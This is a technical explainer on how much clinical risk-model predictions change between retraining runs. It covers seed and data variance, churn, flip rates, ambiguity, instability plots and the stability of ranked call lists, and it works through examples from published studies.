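Suppose the hospital draws 25 bootstrap samples and trains a model with each of two seeds on every sample, for 50 runs. For one patient, the variance between seeds on the same sample averages 9, which is a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The hospital also averages each sample's two scores and finds that these 25 averages have a variance of 20.5. This includes some seed noise, because an average of two scores still has half the seed variance, or 4.5. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 16 from the data, which is a standard deviation of 4 points. The total variance is therefore 25, and the seed accounts for 36% of it. With so few runs, the split for any single patient is rough, and the subtraction can give a negative number, so the hospital should average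 the variances over many patients.

In the same runs, comparing the two seeds within each sample gives the churn due to the seed alone, and comparing runs from different samples gives the churn due to the seed and the sample together.

Ten samples with five seeds each would also take 50 runs but would be less informative. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a similar breakdown to study trained agents on simulated maps, with separate terms for the training seed, the map and the noise in repeated tests. Its formula for the variance of an average shows how many of each to use. For the patient above, the variance of the average score is 16 divided by the number of samples, plus 9 divided by the total number of runs, which gives 0.82 with 25 samples and 1.78 with ten. When the data matter more than the seed, adding samples is better than adding seeds beyond two per sample, the minimum for separating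 the effects.

Fifty runs of this kind are not 50 independent datasets. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) makes the same point about its own test, which combined five seeds with five fixed divisions of the data. The ranking of two model versions changed from seed to seed, but the test could not show whether new divisions would have changed it too.

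### Changing the type of model

Analysts often choose between several types of model that perform about equally well. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, examined how that choice affects patients. They used data on 6,087 people with suspected deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), of whom 1,146 (19%) had the condition. They trained five types of model on the same six predictors, such as age and a blood test called D-dimer. Three of the five had an AUC of 0.84.

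Missing a clot can be fatal, so they used a very low threshold of 2%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a clot whom the model puts at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it puts below it. The last two columns convert the published rates into approximate numbers of patients.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots missed | Patients correctly ruled out |
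|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 31% | 20 | 1,500 |
| Ridge regression (penalises large weights) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 82% | 75% | 200 | 3,700 |

Ridge regression gave every patient a predicted risk above 2%, so it could not rule anyone out at this threshold. The neural network ruled out most patients and missed almost a fifth of the clots.

Much of this difference is probably due to calibration near the threshold. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the neural network as well calibrated, but about 5% of the patients it scored below 2% had a clot, when fewer than 2% should have. Ridge regression seems to have slightly overestimated the risk, since logistic regression identified some 1,500 patients with a clot rate of only about 2%, and ridge scored all of them above 2%. An error of one percentage point is hard to see on a calibration plot that runs from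 0 to 100%, but it can move a large group across a 2% threshold. Recalibrating the models would probably bring their sensitivity and specificity much closer together.

Some patients might still get different results. One patient scored 2.8% with ridge regression, 1.2% with the neural network and 1.1% with logistic regression. The two models with lower AUCs, a random forest and a support vector machine, gave the same patient 0% and 10% respectively. The study cannot show how many such disagreements would remain after recalibration.

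The study has two other limitations. The researchers tested the models on the same patients they had trained them on, which tends to overstate performance, especially for flexible models. They also trained each type of model only once, so some of the difference between the neural network and the regressions could be ordinary variation between runs. Daga and Ramu addressed the second problem by training two types of image network on the same data, with ten seeds each, and comparing how readily each network forgot each training image. On the retinal scans, the average correlation between runs was 0.45 for one type and 0.59 for the other, but only 0.30 between runs of different types. The type of network therefore made a difference beyond the effect of the seed, which a single run of each type could not have shown.

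### How many runs

Riley and Collins recommend at least 200 bootstrap samples, and Miller and Blume used 100 runs. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* criticizes earlier work for recommending averaging over "enough" seeds without giving a number. The right number depends on what the hospital wants to know.

Estimating average churn takes only a few runs, because even one pair compares predictions for 10,000 patients. If the hospital's 1,000 unsettled patients flip independently, a single pair of runs would come within 32 of the expected 500 flips in 95% of cases. A third or fourth run helps to check that the first pair was not unusual.

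Identifying unstable patients takes more runs than estimating average churn. If 90% of runs predict "yes" for a patient, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all agree. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Estimating the spread of a patient's scores also takes many runs, because the limits of the middle 95% depend on the most extreme scores. With 20 runs, the limits are close to the highest and lowest scores, and with 100 they depend on the two or three scores at each end. A reasonable plan is about ten runs for average churn and 100 to 200 for statements about individual patients.

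More runs give many more pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Daga and Ramu's ten runs formed 45 pairs. Their confidence intervals were two to two and a half times as wide when they resampled whole runs as when they treated the pairs as separate observations.

If a model is so expensive to train that the hospital can afford only two runs, the second run should change everything that the next real retraining will change, usually both the seed and the data. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible on a small budget, though their aim is to estimate average performance. Two runs give a fair estimate of the size of churn but cannot separate its causes. They should not be used to label patients as stable, because about 500 of the 1,000 unsettled patients will get the same prediction twice and look just like the patients whose predictions never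 change. If the hospital still has the data and settings behind its current model, that model can serve as one of the runs, so two new trainings would make three runs.

### Designs that mislead

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, which is useful for finding bugs, but it does not make the predictions less arbitrary. In *Improving reproducibility*, researchers trained a small neural network on the same 100 cases with 1,000 different seeds. For one new case, the scores from 75% of pairs of seeds were more than 10 percentage points apart. A team that fixed any one of those seeds would see the same score every time and might call the model stable. A fixed seed also does little to keep predictions the same at the next update. Jordan's image networks diverged almost as much after a tiny change to one starting weight as they did with a new seed, and adding new training records is a bigger change.

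Another mistake is to draw a new test set for every run. Each patient then has predictions from only some of the runs, and differences between runs are partly differences between patients. The advice to use several test sets comes from work on estimating average performance. In simulations, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared 20 training runs on one fixed split of the data with 20 runs on different splits. Varying the split gave a better estimate because extra runs on the fixed split could not remove the error from its particular test cases. A hospital that wants to measure both accuracy and churn can vary the test cases for accuracy and keep a fixed group of patients for churn.

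Varying only the seed is also misleading when the actual retraining will use new data. Miller and Blume's logistic regression was deterministic, so its spread across seeds was zero and it would have passed any seed-only test. But when the 500 training cases changed, a case with a true risk of about 45% had a typical spread of 26 points.

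## Measuring instability in scores and yes-or-no decisions

The usual measures of instability are all calculated from a table of scores like the earlier one for patients A, B and C. The table below shows invented scores for six patients over ten runs. The threshold is again 20%, and scores at or above it are in bold and count as a "yes".

| Patient | Run 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
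| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 18 | **23** | **21** | 17 | **24** | **22** | **26** | 19 | **21** | **25** |
| C | **55** | **71** | **62** | **48** | **66** | **58** | **52** | **69** | **60** | **64** |
| D | **22** | 16 | 19 | **25** | **21** | 18 | 15 | **23** | 17 | **24** |
| E | 12 | 14 | 11 | **21** | 13 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| F | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

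### Five measures

In the formulas, n is the number of patients and R is the number of runs. For a given patient, Y runs predict "yes" and N runs predict "no".

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Churn between two runs | patients with different decisions / n | How many decisions change if one run replaces the other? |
| Flip rate of a patient | 2·Y·N / (R·(R − 1)) | How often do two runs disagree about this patient? |
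| Self-consistency of a patient | 1 − flip rate | How often do two runs agree about this patient? |
| Score spread of a patient | 97.5th percentile of the scores − 2.5th percentile | How far does this patient's score move? |
| Ambiguity | patients with at least one "yes" and one "no" / n | How many patients get different decisions from any two of the runs? |

Patient B has seven "yes" and three "no" predictions. The ten runs form 45 pairs, and in 7 × 3 = 21 of them, one run predicts "yes" and the other "no". B's flip rate is therefore 21/45, or 2·7·3/(10·9) = 0.47.

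| Patient | "Yes" runs | Flip rate | Self-consistency | Score spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| D | 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 10 |
| E | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 10 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Runs 1 and 2 disagree about B and D, so the churn between them is 2/6, or 33%. Churn is 0% between runs 2 and 3 and 50% between runs 2 and 4. Across all 45 pairs of runs, it averages 20%, which is also the average of the six flip rates. Ambiguity is 50%, because three of the six patients (B, D and E) each have at least one "yes" and one "no".

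In the long run, two independent runs can disagree about a patient at most half the time. D's flip rate is higher than that because its ten runs split evenly, so each run disagrees with five others and agrees with only four. The excess shrinks as runs are added, and with 101 runs the highest possible flip rate is 0.505. The formula is still right on average over many sets of ten runs, because the runs will often split six to four or seven to three on patients with q = 0.5, which gives a lower flip rate.

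Score spread and flip rate can rank patients very differently. C again has the widest spread, but C's score never crosses the threshold. Miller and Blume recommend using both measures, which they call "empirical prediction interval width" and "empirical decision flip rate". Score spread is also a rough measure with so few runs. The middle 95% of E's scores ends at 19.9%, just below the threshold, although run 4 put E above it.

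### Why ambiguity grows with the number of runs

A patient counts towards ambiguity if even one run gives a different decision, and later runs cannot change that. Adding runs can therefore raise ambiguity but never lower it. The average flip rate can move up or down at random, because a new run brings agreements as well as disagreements, but it settles as more runs are added.

If a share q of all possible runs would predict "yes" for a patient, the probability that R runs include both answers is 1 − q^R − (1 − q)^R. For a patient with q = 0.99, that is 2% with two runs, 10% with ten and 63% with 100. Suppose that 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have q = 0.5, another 2,000 have q = 0.99, and the rest never flip. The expected figures are:

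| Runs | Average flip rate | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 11.9% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 30.0% |

The pipeline is the same in every row. A team that reports 12% ambiguity from ten runs may have a less stable model than one that reports 20% from 100. To compare them fairly, the second team can draw many sets of ten from its 100 runs, compute the ambiguity of each set, and average the results.

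In this example, the figure stops growing at 30%, once every patient who can flip has done so. Real figures may level off sooner. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that ambiguity settled very early on a dataset for predicting employment, as long as the models differed in both their training data and their settings. How soon the figure levels off depends on how many people have a small chance of flipping, which a few runs cannot show.

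Figures reported as ambiguity can differ in how the models were found and how the tolerance was defined, as well as in the number of runs, which makes them hard to compare. For COMPAS, the figures from Marx and colleagues given earlier were 10% for 1,100 logistic regressions and 44% for an exhaustive search. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) reports 38% for the same data from only 100 sampled models, with a tolerance defined by test loss instead of accuracy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports that a larger set of near-equivalent models did not always have higher ambiguity when the sets came from different sources of randomness.

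Marx and colleagues originally defined ambiguity relative to a baseline model, as the share of cases that at least one near-equivalent model classifies differently. For yes-or-no decisions, this equals the ambiguity defined above if the baseline is one of the runs. They also defined discrepancy, the largest churn between the baseline and any single alternative. If run 1 is the baseline, discrepancy is 33% in the small table, because no other run changes the decisions for B, D and E together. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision depends on which model is chosen, and discrepancy is the largest share whose decision could change if the baseline were replaced once.

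*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* extends ambiguity to scores by counting the people whose score moves at least a chosen distance from the baseline. With run 1 as the baseline and a distance of 10 points, only C counts, although C is one of the three patients whose decision never changes.

### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which a model's scores can be stable: the average score, the distribution of scores, the scores of subgroups and the scores of individuals. They illustrated the levels with a simulated population in which half the people had the outcome, one predictor was useful and ten were noise. They trained 1,000 penalised logistic regressions, each on a different sample of 100 people, and applied all of them to the same 100,000 people.

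| Level | Result across the 1,000 models |
|---|---|
| Average score of everyone | 95% of the averages were between 42% and 58% |
| Distribution of scores | Its shape differed noticeably between models |
| Average score of a low-risk subgroup | Mostly between 10% and 30% |
| Score of one person with a true risk of about 50% | Between 14% and 85% |

A stable average and stable calibration do not guarantee stable individual scores. A published sample-size rule sets a minimum of 385 people for this problem. With 385 people, the average and the calibration were fairly stable, but individual scores still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the person with a true risk of 50% could get a score about 10 percentage points too high or too low.

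### Instability plots

A real hospital doesn't know anyone's true risk, so Riley and Collins compare retrained models with the original one. The team scores every patient in the training data with the original model, retrains the model on bootstrap samples, as described earlier, and scores the same patients with each retrained model. With 200 samples, each patient has one original score and 200 alternatives.

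The main display is the prediction instability plot, with each patient's original score on the horizontal axis and their scores from the bootstrap models on the vertical axis. If the model were perfectly stable, every point would lie on the diagonal. Two more lines usually mark the middle 95% of the bootstrap scores. Riley and Collins call this range a stability interval. They reject the term "confidence interval" because it would suggest that the patient's true risk probably lies inside.

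The average distance from the diagonal is the mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE. Despite the name, it compares the bootstrap scores with the original score, whether or not the original score was right. For a logistic regression trained on 40,830 heart-attack patients, the average MAPE was 0.27 percentage points. With only 300 patients, the average was 3 points and the largest value for any patient was 17. Since an average can hide such cases, Riley and Collins recommend plotting each patient's MAPE against the original score.

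A calibration instability plot overlays the calibration curves of all the bootstrap models. A decision curve instability plot does the same for net benefit, which weighs correctly identified patients against false alarms at each possible threshold. In the 300-patient example, every bootstrap model had a positive net benefit at thresholds up to 20%, but only some did between 30% and 50%. An unstable model may therefore still be useful overall at the threshold a hospital uses.

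For yes-or-no decisions, Riley and Collins plot the classification instability index, which is the share of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. Unlike the flip rate, the index compares every bootstrap model with the same original model. If the ten runs in the small table were bootstrap models, B's index would be 30% if the original model had said "yes" and 70% if it had said "no". B's flip rate is 47% either way. A hospital that has already chosen its model can use the index to see which decisions to doubt, whereas the flip rate describes the pipeline.

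### Reading a plot against a threshold

Drawing the threshold on both axes of a prediction instability plot divides it into four parts. Points in the upper left represent patients whom the original model put below the threshold and a bootstrap model put above it, and points in the lower right represent the reverse. Vertical scatter within the other two parts does not change any decision.

Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2025) read their plot this way in *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth*. Their model used data on 9,768 French children, and they counted a predicted risk of 8% or more as high. For a child with an original risk of 30%, the stability interval ran from 22% to 41%, so nearly every bootstrap model would have classified the child as high-risk. Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2026) did the same with data on 6,021 English children in *Predicting 7-year-olds mental health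 in the perinatal period*. The interval for a child with a predicted risk of 20% ran from 10% to 30%, which was again entirely above the threshold.

The English example is reassuring about very few children. Only 142 of the 6,021 had a predicted risk of 15% or more, and the median was 4%. The classification instability plot confirmed that the children whose classification could change were those with a predicted risk near 8%. The average MAPE of 0.8 percentage points is also larger than it looks, because it is a fifth of the median risk. A more informative summary would give the interval for a child at 7% or 9%, and the number of children in that range.

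The same scatter can matter more with a different threshold. Riley and colleagues applied a threshold of 10% to their model trained on 500 heart-attack patients. Some patients with an original risk of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model. When the model was trained on all 40,830 patients, the index was small except for original risks very close to 10%.

Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues (2026) describe a much less stable model in *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*. The model used brain scans to predict which patients with acromegaly, a disorder of excess growth hormone, would respond to a class of drugs. The researchers had 49 patients and repeated the model-building 1,000 times. The average MAPE was 17.6 percentage points. At a threshold of 50%, an average of 26.3% of the bootstrap models classified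 a patient differently from the original model. For six patients, most bootstrap models disagreed with the original.

The model's calibration looked good, with a slope of 1.08 against an ideal of 1, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the instability. The stability analysis tested a version of the model that used three image features selected by an algorithm and had an AUC of 0.73. The paper's headline AUC of 0.80 comes from a version that used features selected by an expert, and that version's stability is unknown.

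More data narrows the unstable zone around a threshold but does not remove it. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* examines a model for acute kidney injury with 20,413 participants and a threshold of 10%. The probability that a person's score would fall on the wrong side of the threshold averaged 2.2%, with a median of 0. The maximum was still 50%, because someone whose risk is exactly at the threshold is equally likely to be scored on either side, however precise the model is.

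### Self-consistency in the COMPAS data

Cooper and colleagues introduced self-consistency to study how arbitrary individual predictions are in datasets commonly used to test fairness. In the experiment with 101 random forests described earlier, about half of the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The results hardly varied across ten different divisions of the data into training and test cases.

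Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of runs, whereas some earlier work compared each run with the majority vote. If 50 forests predict "yes" and 51 predict "no", one changed vote reverses the majority, and the 50 forests still predicting "no" now disagree with it. Comparing pairs avoids treating such a narrow majority as the normal prediction.

Self-consistency can also measure agreement among models that do not come from repeated training runs. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) combines it with a search for near-equivalent models. A value of 0.7 then means that 70% of pairs of the models found give a person the same prediction. It is not the probability that the next retraining will agree with the last, because a search can find models that ordinary training would rarely produce.

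### Comparing groups

Some groups of patients may get less stable predictions than others. The simplest check is to compare average flip rates, but the same average can come from many slightly unstable patients or a few very unstable ones. Cooper and colleagues compared whole distributions. For each possible level of self-consistency, they calculated the share of each group at or below it, which gives one rising curve per group. They measured the difference between two groups with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is defined as the area between their curves. In practice, they averaged the vertical gap between the curves over the 51 values that self-consistency can take with 101 runs.

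For racial groups in COMPAS, the distance was 0.007, so the curves were almost identical and predictions were about equally unstable for both groups. Even so, a quarter of people had predictions close to a coin toss.

The result was different for Old Adult, a US census dataset that researchers use to predict who has a high income. Most people in it had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less stable for men than for women. The distance between their self-consistency distributions was 0.127, which means that the share of men at or below a given level was, on average across the possible levels, about 13 percentage points higher than the share of women. This is probably because relatively few women in the data had high incomes, so more of them were far from the decision boundary and consistently got a "no". If so, men and women with similar scores might have similar flip rates.

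Riley and Collins found that, in a model trained on 752 heart-attack patients, average MAPE was 2.7 percentage points for women and 1.7 for men. They considered the difference small and suggested that it might be because women had slightly higher predicted risks, and higher risks tend to vary more. A hospital that finds a gap between groups should therefore also compare patients with similar average scores. If the gap remains, a plausible cause is that one group has too few training records, and collecting more may help.

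Differences in error rates between groups also vary from run to run. Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on the same task could have very different group error rates, and that most of the apparent unfairness in the standard datasets disappeared after they combined many models and withheld the least consistent predictions. They argue that comparisons based on one or a few models are unreliable. The Old Adult dataset was one of only two exceptions, so the finding does not mean that measured gaps are always noise.

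### How certain the estimates are

Pairs of runs are not independent. In the small table, all nine disagreements about patient E involve run 4. Without that run, E's flip rate would be 0 instead of 0.20, and average churn would fall from 20% to 16%.

Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points for average churn. Leaving out each run in turn and recalculating gives 5.1 points, about twice as large.

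To calculate an interval by resampling whole runs, the hospital draws ten runs with replacement from its original ten, keeping each run's full column of predictions, and recalculates average churn. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A run drawn twice always agrees with its own copy, which would lower churn by about a tenth on average, so the calculation should skip those pairs. For a difference between two groups, each draw should use the same runs for both.

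If the hospital wants to know about its current 10,000 patients, it should keep them fixed. If those patients represent future patients, it should also resample them each time, which widens the interval.

Estimates for individual patients are much less certain. With seven "yes" predictions in ten runs, patient B's true share of "yes" predictions could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the long-run flip rate anywhere from 12% to 50%. With 70 in 100 runs, the share is between 60% and 79% and the flip rate between 33% and 48%.

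Each run scores all of a hospital's patients, so the same runs can be used to estimate every patient's share of "yes" predictions. Estimating it for 10,000 patients still takes more runs than for one, because the chance that at least one estimate is far off increases with the number of patients. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023), which studies training that adds random noise to protect privacy, proves that the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and cautious bound, about 185 runs are enough to estimate one patient's share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 645 are enough to do so for all 10,000 patients at once.

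### Stable but wrong

Self-consistency is calculated without outcomes, as Cooper and colleagues warn, so patient F's value of 1 is not evidence that the ten predictions are right. A useless model that gave every patient the same score would also have no churn and no ambiguity.

The English model of children's mental health is a less extreme case. Butler and colleagues describe its stability as good, but its AUC was only 0.66. At the 8% threshold, it missed 210 of the 304 children who later had poor mental health. Since most children's classifications hardly changed between bootstrap models, a model retrained on similar data would probably miss many of the same children.

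Flip rates also ignore the size of a change. A patient who goes from 19% to 21% counts as much as one who goes from 5% to 60%, which is another reason to look at score spread as well. All of these measures reflect only the runs that went into them. If the hospital starts serving a new district with much older patients, 200 bootstrap models could agree closely on those patients' risks and still all be badly calibrated for them.

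## Measuring changes in ranked lists and shortlists

When a call list has a fixed number of places, a patient can lose their place even though their score has gone up. Suppose the nurses have time to phone only two of the six patients in the small table. In run 1, they call C (55%) and D (22%). In run 10, D's score is higher, at 24%, but B's has gone from 18% to 25%, so B gets the second call instead of D. With the 20% threshold, the nurses would have called D both times.

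One advantage of ranked lists is that they don't change when retraining raises or lowers every score by the same amount. If a retrained model gave every patient an extra 3 points, more patients would cross the threshold, but the top 200 would be the same people.

Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, analyse how applicants to schools and jobs affect one another's chances when the pool changes but the selection rule stays the same. If a full programme ranks everyone in a single order, a new applicant can displace only the lowest-ranked person admitted. Under other rules, a new applicant can affect more people. In one of their examples, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and fills the remaining places with bassists. When one more cellist applies, the department admits the cellist and a violinist it had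 previously rejected, and two bassists lose their places. A hospital that balances its call list in a similar way, for example by district, should compare the final lists from two runs as well as the 200 highest scores.

### How many patients two lists share

The usual measure of top-K overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of K patients share m of them, then:

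J = m / (2K − m)

Suppose two runs of the hospital's model each produce a list of 200 patients, and the two lists have a Jaccard index of 0.6. The lists share 150 patients, and 250 patients are on at least one list, so J = 150/250. Replacing one list with the other removes 50 patients and adds 50 others.

The index is easy to misread, because 0.6 means that the lists share 75% of their members, not 60%. The general conversion is:

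shared fraction = m / K = 2J / (1 + J)

| Jaccard index | Shared fraction | Patients who keep their place, out of 200 | Patients who lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 189 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 86% | 171 | 29 |
| 0.60 | 75% | 150 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 133 | 67 |
| 0.33 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 36 | 164 |

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, report the shared fraction itself, which they find easier to interpret. For two lists of equal length, the shared fraction and the Jaccard index can each be calculated from the other. An average over many pairs of runs can be converted only approximately, so it is better to convert each pair's value before averaging.

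Some overlap arises by chance. Two random lists of K from N candidates share K²/N members on average (Qiu, Xu and Wang, 2026, *From Benchmarks to the Bench*). For the hospital's lists of 200, that is four patients, which hardly matters. Two random lists of 2,000 from the same patients would share 400, or 20%, so a comparison between short and long lists should allow for chance overlap.

Ties also need a rule. If four patients have the same score and only two places are left, software might choose among them by record number, which would make the list look more stable than the scores justify. Qiu and colleagues instead divide the remaining places equally, so each of the four would count as half a member.

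With more than two runs, the hospital can average the overlap over all pairs or count the patients who are on every list. Adding runs can never raise that count, for the same reason that it can never lower ambiguity.

### Comparing the order of patients

The Jaccard index ignores order, so a patient who drops from 1st to 199th counts as unchanged. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures order. It takes every possible pair of patients and checks whether both runs rank the same one higher:

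τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.9 means 95% of pairs keep their order.

The top-weighted form gives more weight to pairs that include a highly ranked patient. In the version that Lopez-Martinez and colleagues use, a patient of rank r has a weight of 1/(r + 1), and a pair's weight is the sum of its two patients' weights. Ranks start at zero, so the first patient has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the 200th 1/200. In a ranking of 10,000 patients, the top 200 have 60% of the total weight.

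The right measure depends on what the nurses do with the list. If they phone all 200 patients in the same week, only membership matters and the Jaccard index is enough. If they start at the top and may run out of time, the order matters too, and it helps to add a top-weighted measure. Another such measure is rank-biased overlap, which compares the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on of both lists and averages the fractions they share, giving the shortest lists the most weight. Plain τ suits a programme that will eventually reach all 10,000 patients and uses the scores only to decide the order.

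A shortlist can change completely while the rank correlation stays high, although a high correlation is often taken as evidence that the shortlist is stable. Suppose retraining swaps the patients ranked 1–200 with those ranked 201–400, keeping the order within each group, and changes nothing else. Every patient on the call list is replaced, so the Jaccard index is 0. But only 200 × 200 = 40,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs change order, so τ is 0.998. Even the top-weighted form is 0.97, because most of its weight comes from comparing top patients with people far below them, and those pairs keep their order.

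### Crowding at the cutoff

The earlier formula for churn near a threshold also works for a ranked list, except that half of the patients who cross the cutoff are leaving the list and half are joining it:

patients who lose their place ≈ ½ × patients per point at the cutoff × average gap

If there are 25 patients per point around the 200th place and the average gap is 4 points, about 50 patients lose their place. That gives the Jaccard index of 0.6 in the example above.

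The next table keeps the gap at 4 points and varies the length of the list. High scores are usually less common, so in the invented hospital a shorter list has fewer patients per point at its cutoff.

| List length (K) | Patients per point at the cutoff | Patients who lose their place | Share of the list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 0.60 |
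| 2,000 | 125 | 250 | 12.5% | 0.78 |

The longest list has the most changes, but the shortest has the highest turnover as a share of its places, because each tenfold increase in K raises the crowding at the cutoff only fivefold. If crowding also rose tenfold, this share would be the same at every length. Short lists are therefore not always less stable. For example, a list of 20 would hardly change if all its members scored 15 points higher than anyone not on it.

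The formula assumes that patients' scores are spread fairly evenly within a few points of the cutoff and are equally noisy. It is only a rough guide for the top 20, because there are few patients there and their scores may vary more than other patients' scores.

### Monthly call lists at Stanford

Lopez-Martinez and colleagues did the first detailed clinical study of this problem, using the records of 1,576,215 people. They predicted four outcomes over the next 30 days: any emergency admission, and potentially preventable admissions for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), diabetes and heart failure. They used 80% of the patients for training, 10% for tuning the settings and 10% for testing. For each outcome, they did their ten seed-only runs with both a logistic regression and a neural network that had three hidden layers.

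They then simulated a care manager who can contact only a limited number of people. For each month from January 2009 to December 2021, they ranked the test patients by score and selected the top K. Because the test group was a tenth of the full population, a list of 100 corresponds to about 1,000 patients a month in practice.

Overall performance barely changed between runs. For emergency admissions, the AUC was about 0.91 for both types of model. The area under the precision-recall curve is more informative when events are rare, and an emergency admission followed only 0.17% of predictions. The standard deviation of this area was below 0.01 for every model, but the areas were only between about 0.005 and 0.09, so the variation could still be large relative to the area.

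The lists changed much more, especially when K was small. Logistic regression gave more stable lists than the neural network for every outcome and every list length. The patients whom the emergency network ranked highest also had the scores that varied most between runs, which probably contributed to the instability of the short lists.

The rank correlations, averaged over all pairs of runs, were:

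| Outcome | Model | Plain τ | Top-weighted τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any emergency admission | Logistic regression | 0.965 | 0.991 |
| | Neural network | 0.931 | 0.982 |
| COPD | Logistic regression | 0.927 | 0.986 |
| | Neural network | 0.954 | 0.983 |
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.906 | 0.980 |
| | Neural network | 0.588 | 0.831 |
| Heart failure | Logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| | Neural network | 0.885 | 0.970 |

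The diabetes network was by far the least stable. Two runs ordered only about 79% of pairs the same way. It also had the fewest events to learn from, with 701 admissions in about 5 million predictions. But rarity can't fully explain the instability, because the COPD network had only 1,228 events and its rankings were fairly stable.

The top-weighted form would be high even if the order within the top group were quite unstable, as in the invented swap that scored 0.97 with no shared patients. It is therefore doubtful that the higher top-weighted figures mean the order is better preserved among the highest-ranked patients, as Lopez-Martinez and colleagues suggest. Their Jaccard results, which were worst for the shortest lists, are better evidence about the top of the ranking.

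The demographic make-up of the lists changed too. Among the 30 highest-ranked patients, the share of one sex differed by an average of 10.0 percentage points, or three patients, between the emergency-network runs where it was highest and lowest. The average gap was 9.9 points for white patients, 6.0 for Asian patients and 4.4 for Black patients.

Chance alone could produce swings this large, so they do not show that retraining favours one group. If four of the 30 places in each run were filled at random, with a man or a woman equally likely each time, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs would also average about 10 points, although two runs would typically differ by only about one patient. An audit of a single run could therefore misjudge the balance of a short list.

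### Search engines, recommendations and applicants

Research on search and recommendation found the same pattern earlier. In *Consistency and Variation in Kernel Neural Ranking Model* (2018), researchers trained a search model 50 times from random starting weights and compared ten of the runs on 1,000 queries. For 15% of the queries, the ten runs ranked more than five different documents first. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) found that changing the random seed almost always altered the standard performance measures by less than 1% but changed the rankings considerably.

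A tiny change in the data can have a similar effect. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) describes retraining models with the same seed after removing, adding or replacing a single recorded interaction, such as one visit to a place. Overall performance was almost identical, but the top-ten recommendations changed for all users.

Ranked lists can change while measured performance stays stable, partly because many performance measures depend on only one item in each list. Méroué and colleagues studied models that fill gaps in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. Given a drug, the model ranks possible diseases. The standard measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the position of the known correct answer. If that answer stays in second place, the other nine entries in the top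 ten can all change without affecting the measure.

They trained seven types of model on three datasets, using five seeds. On FB15k-237, a dataset of general facts, the RotatE model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.288, with a standard deviation of 0.001. But on average, two runs shared only 4.3 of their top ten answers. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no answer was in the top ten of all five runs, and only 54 of 40,932 queries had the same ten answers in all five.

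RotatE's overlap was even lower on a dataset of word relationships, at 2.3 out of ten. But its performance there also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.039 around an average of 0.326, so the runs were not clearly equivalent. Another model, TransE, kept nearly eight of its top ten answers, and on FB15k-237 it also performed slightly better than RotatE, so greater stability did not require worse performance in that case. Across the study, stability depended more on the type of model than on which source of randomness changed, and moving to a different graphics processor had about as much effect as a new seed.

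Turnover can also be high when researchers use the list to choose which laboratory tests to run. Prastalo and Jablonka report Jaccard indices of 0.03 to 0.56 for top-ten lists on chemistry benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to predict which molecules act on which proteins. They trained it three times on 337,570 pairs of molecules and proteins, changing only the seed. Average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts true matches first, was between 0.908 and 0.922 on the test pairs.

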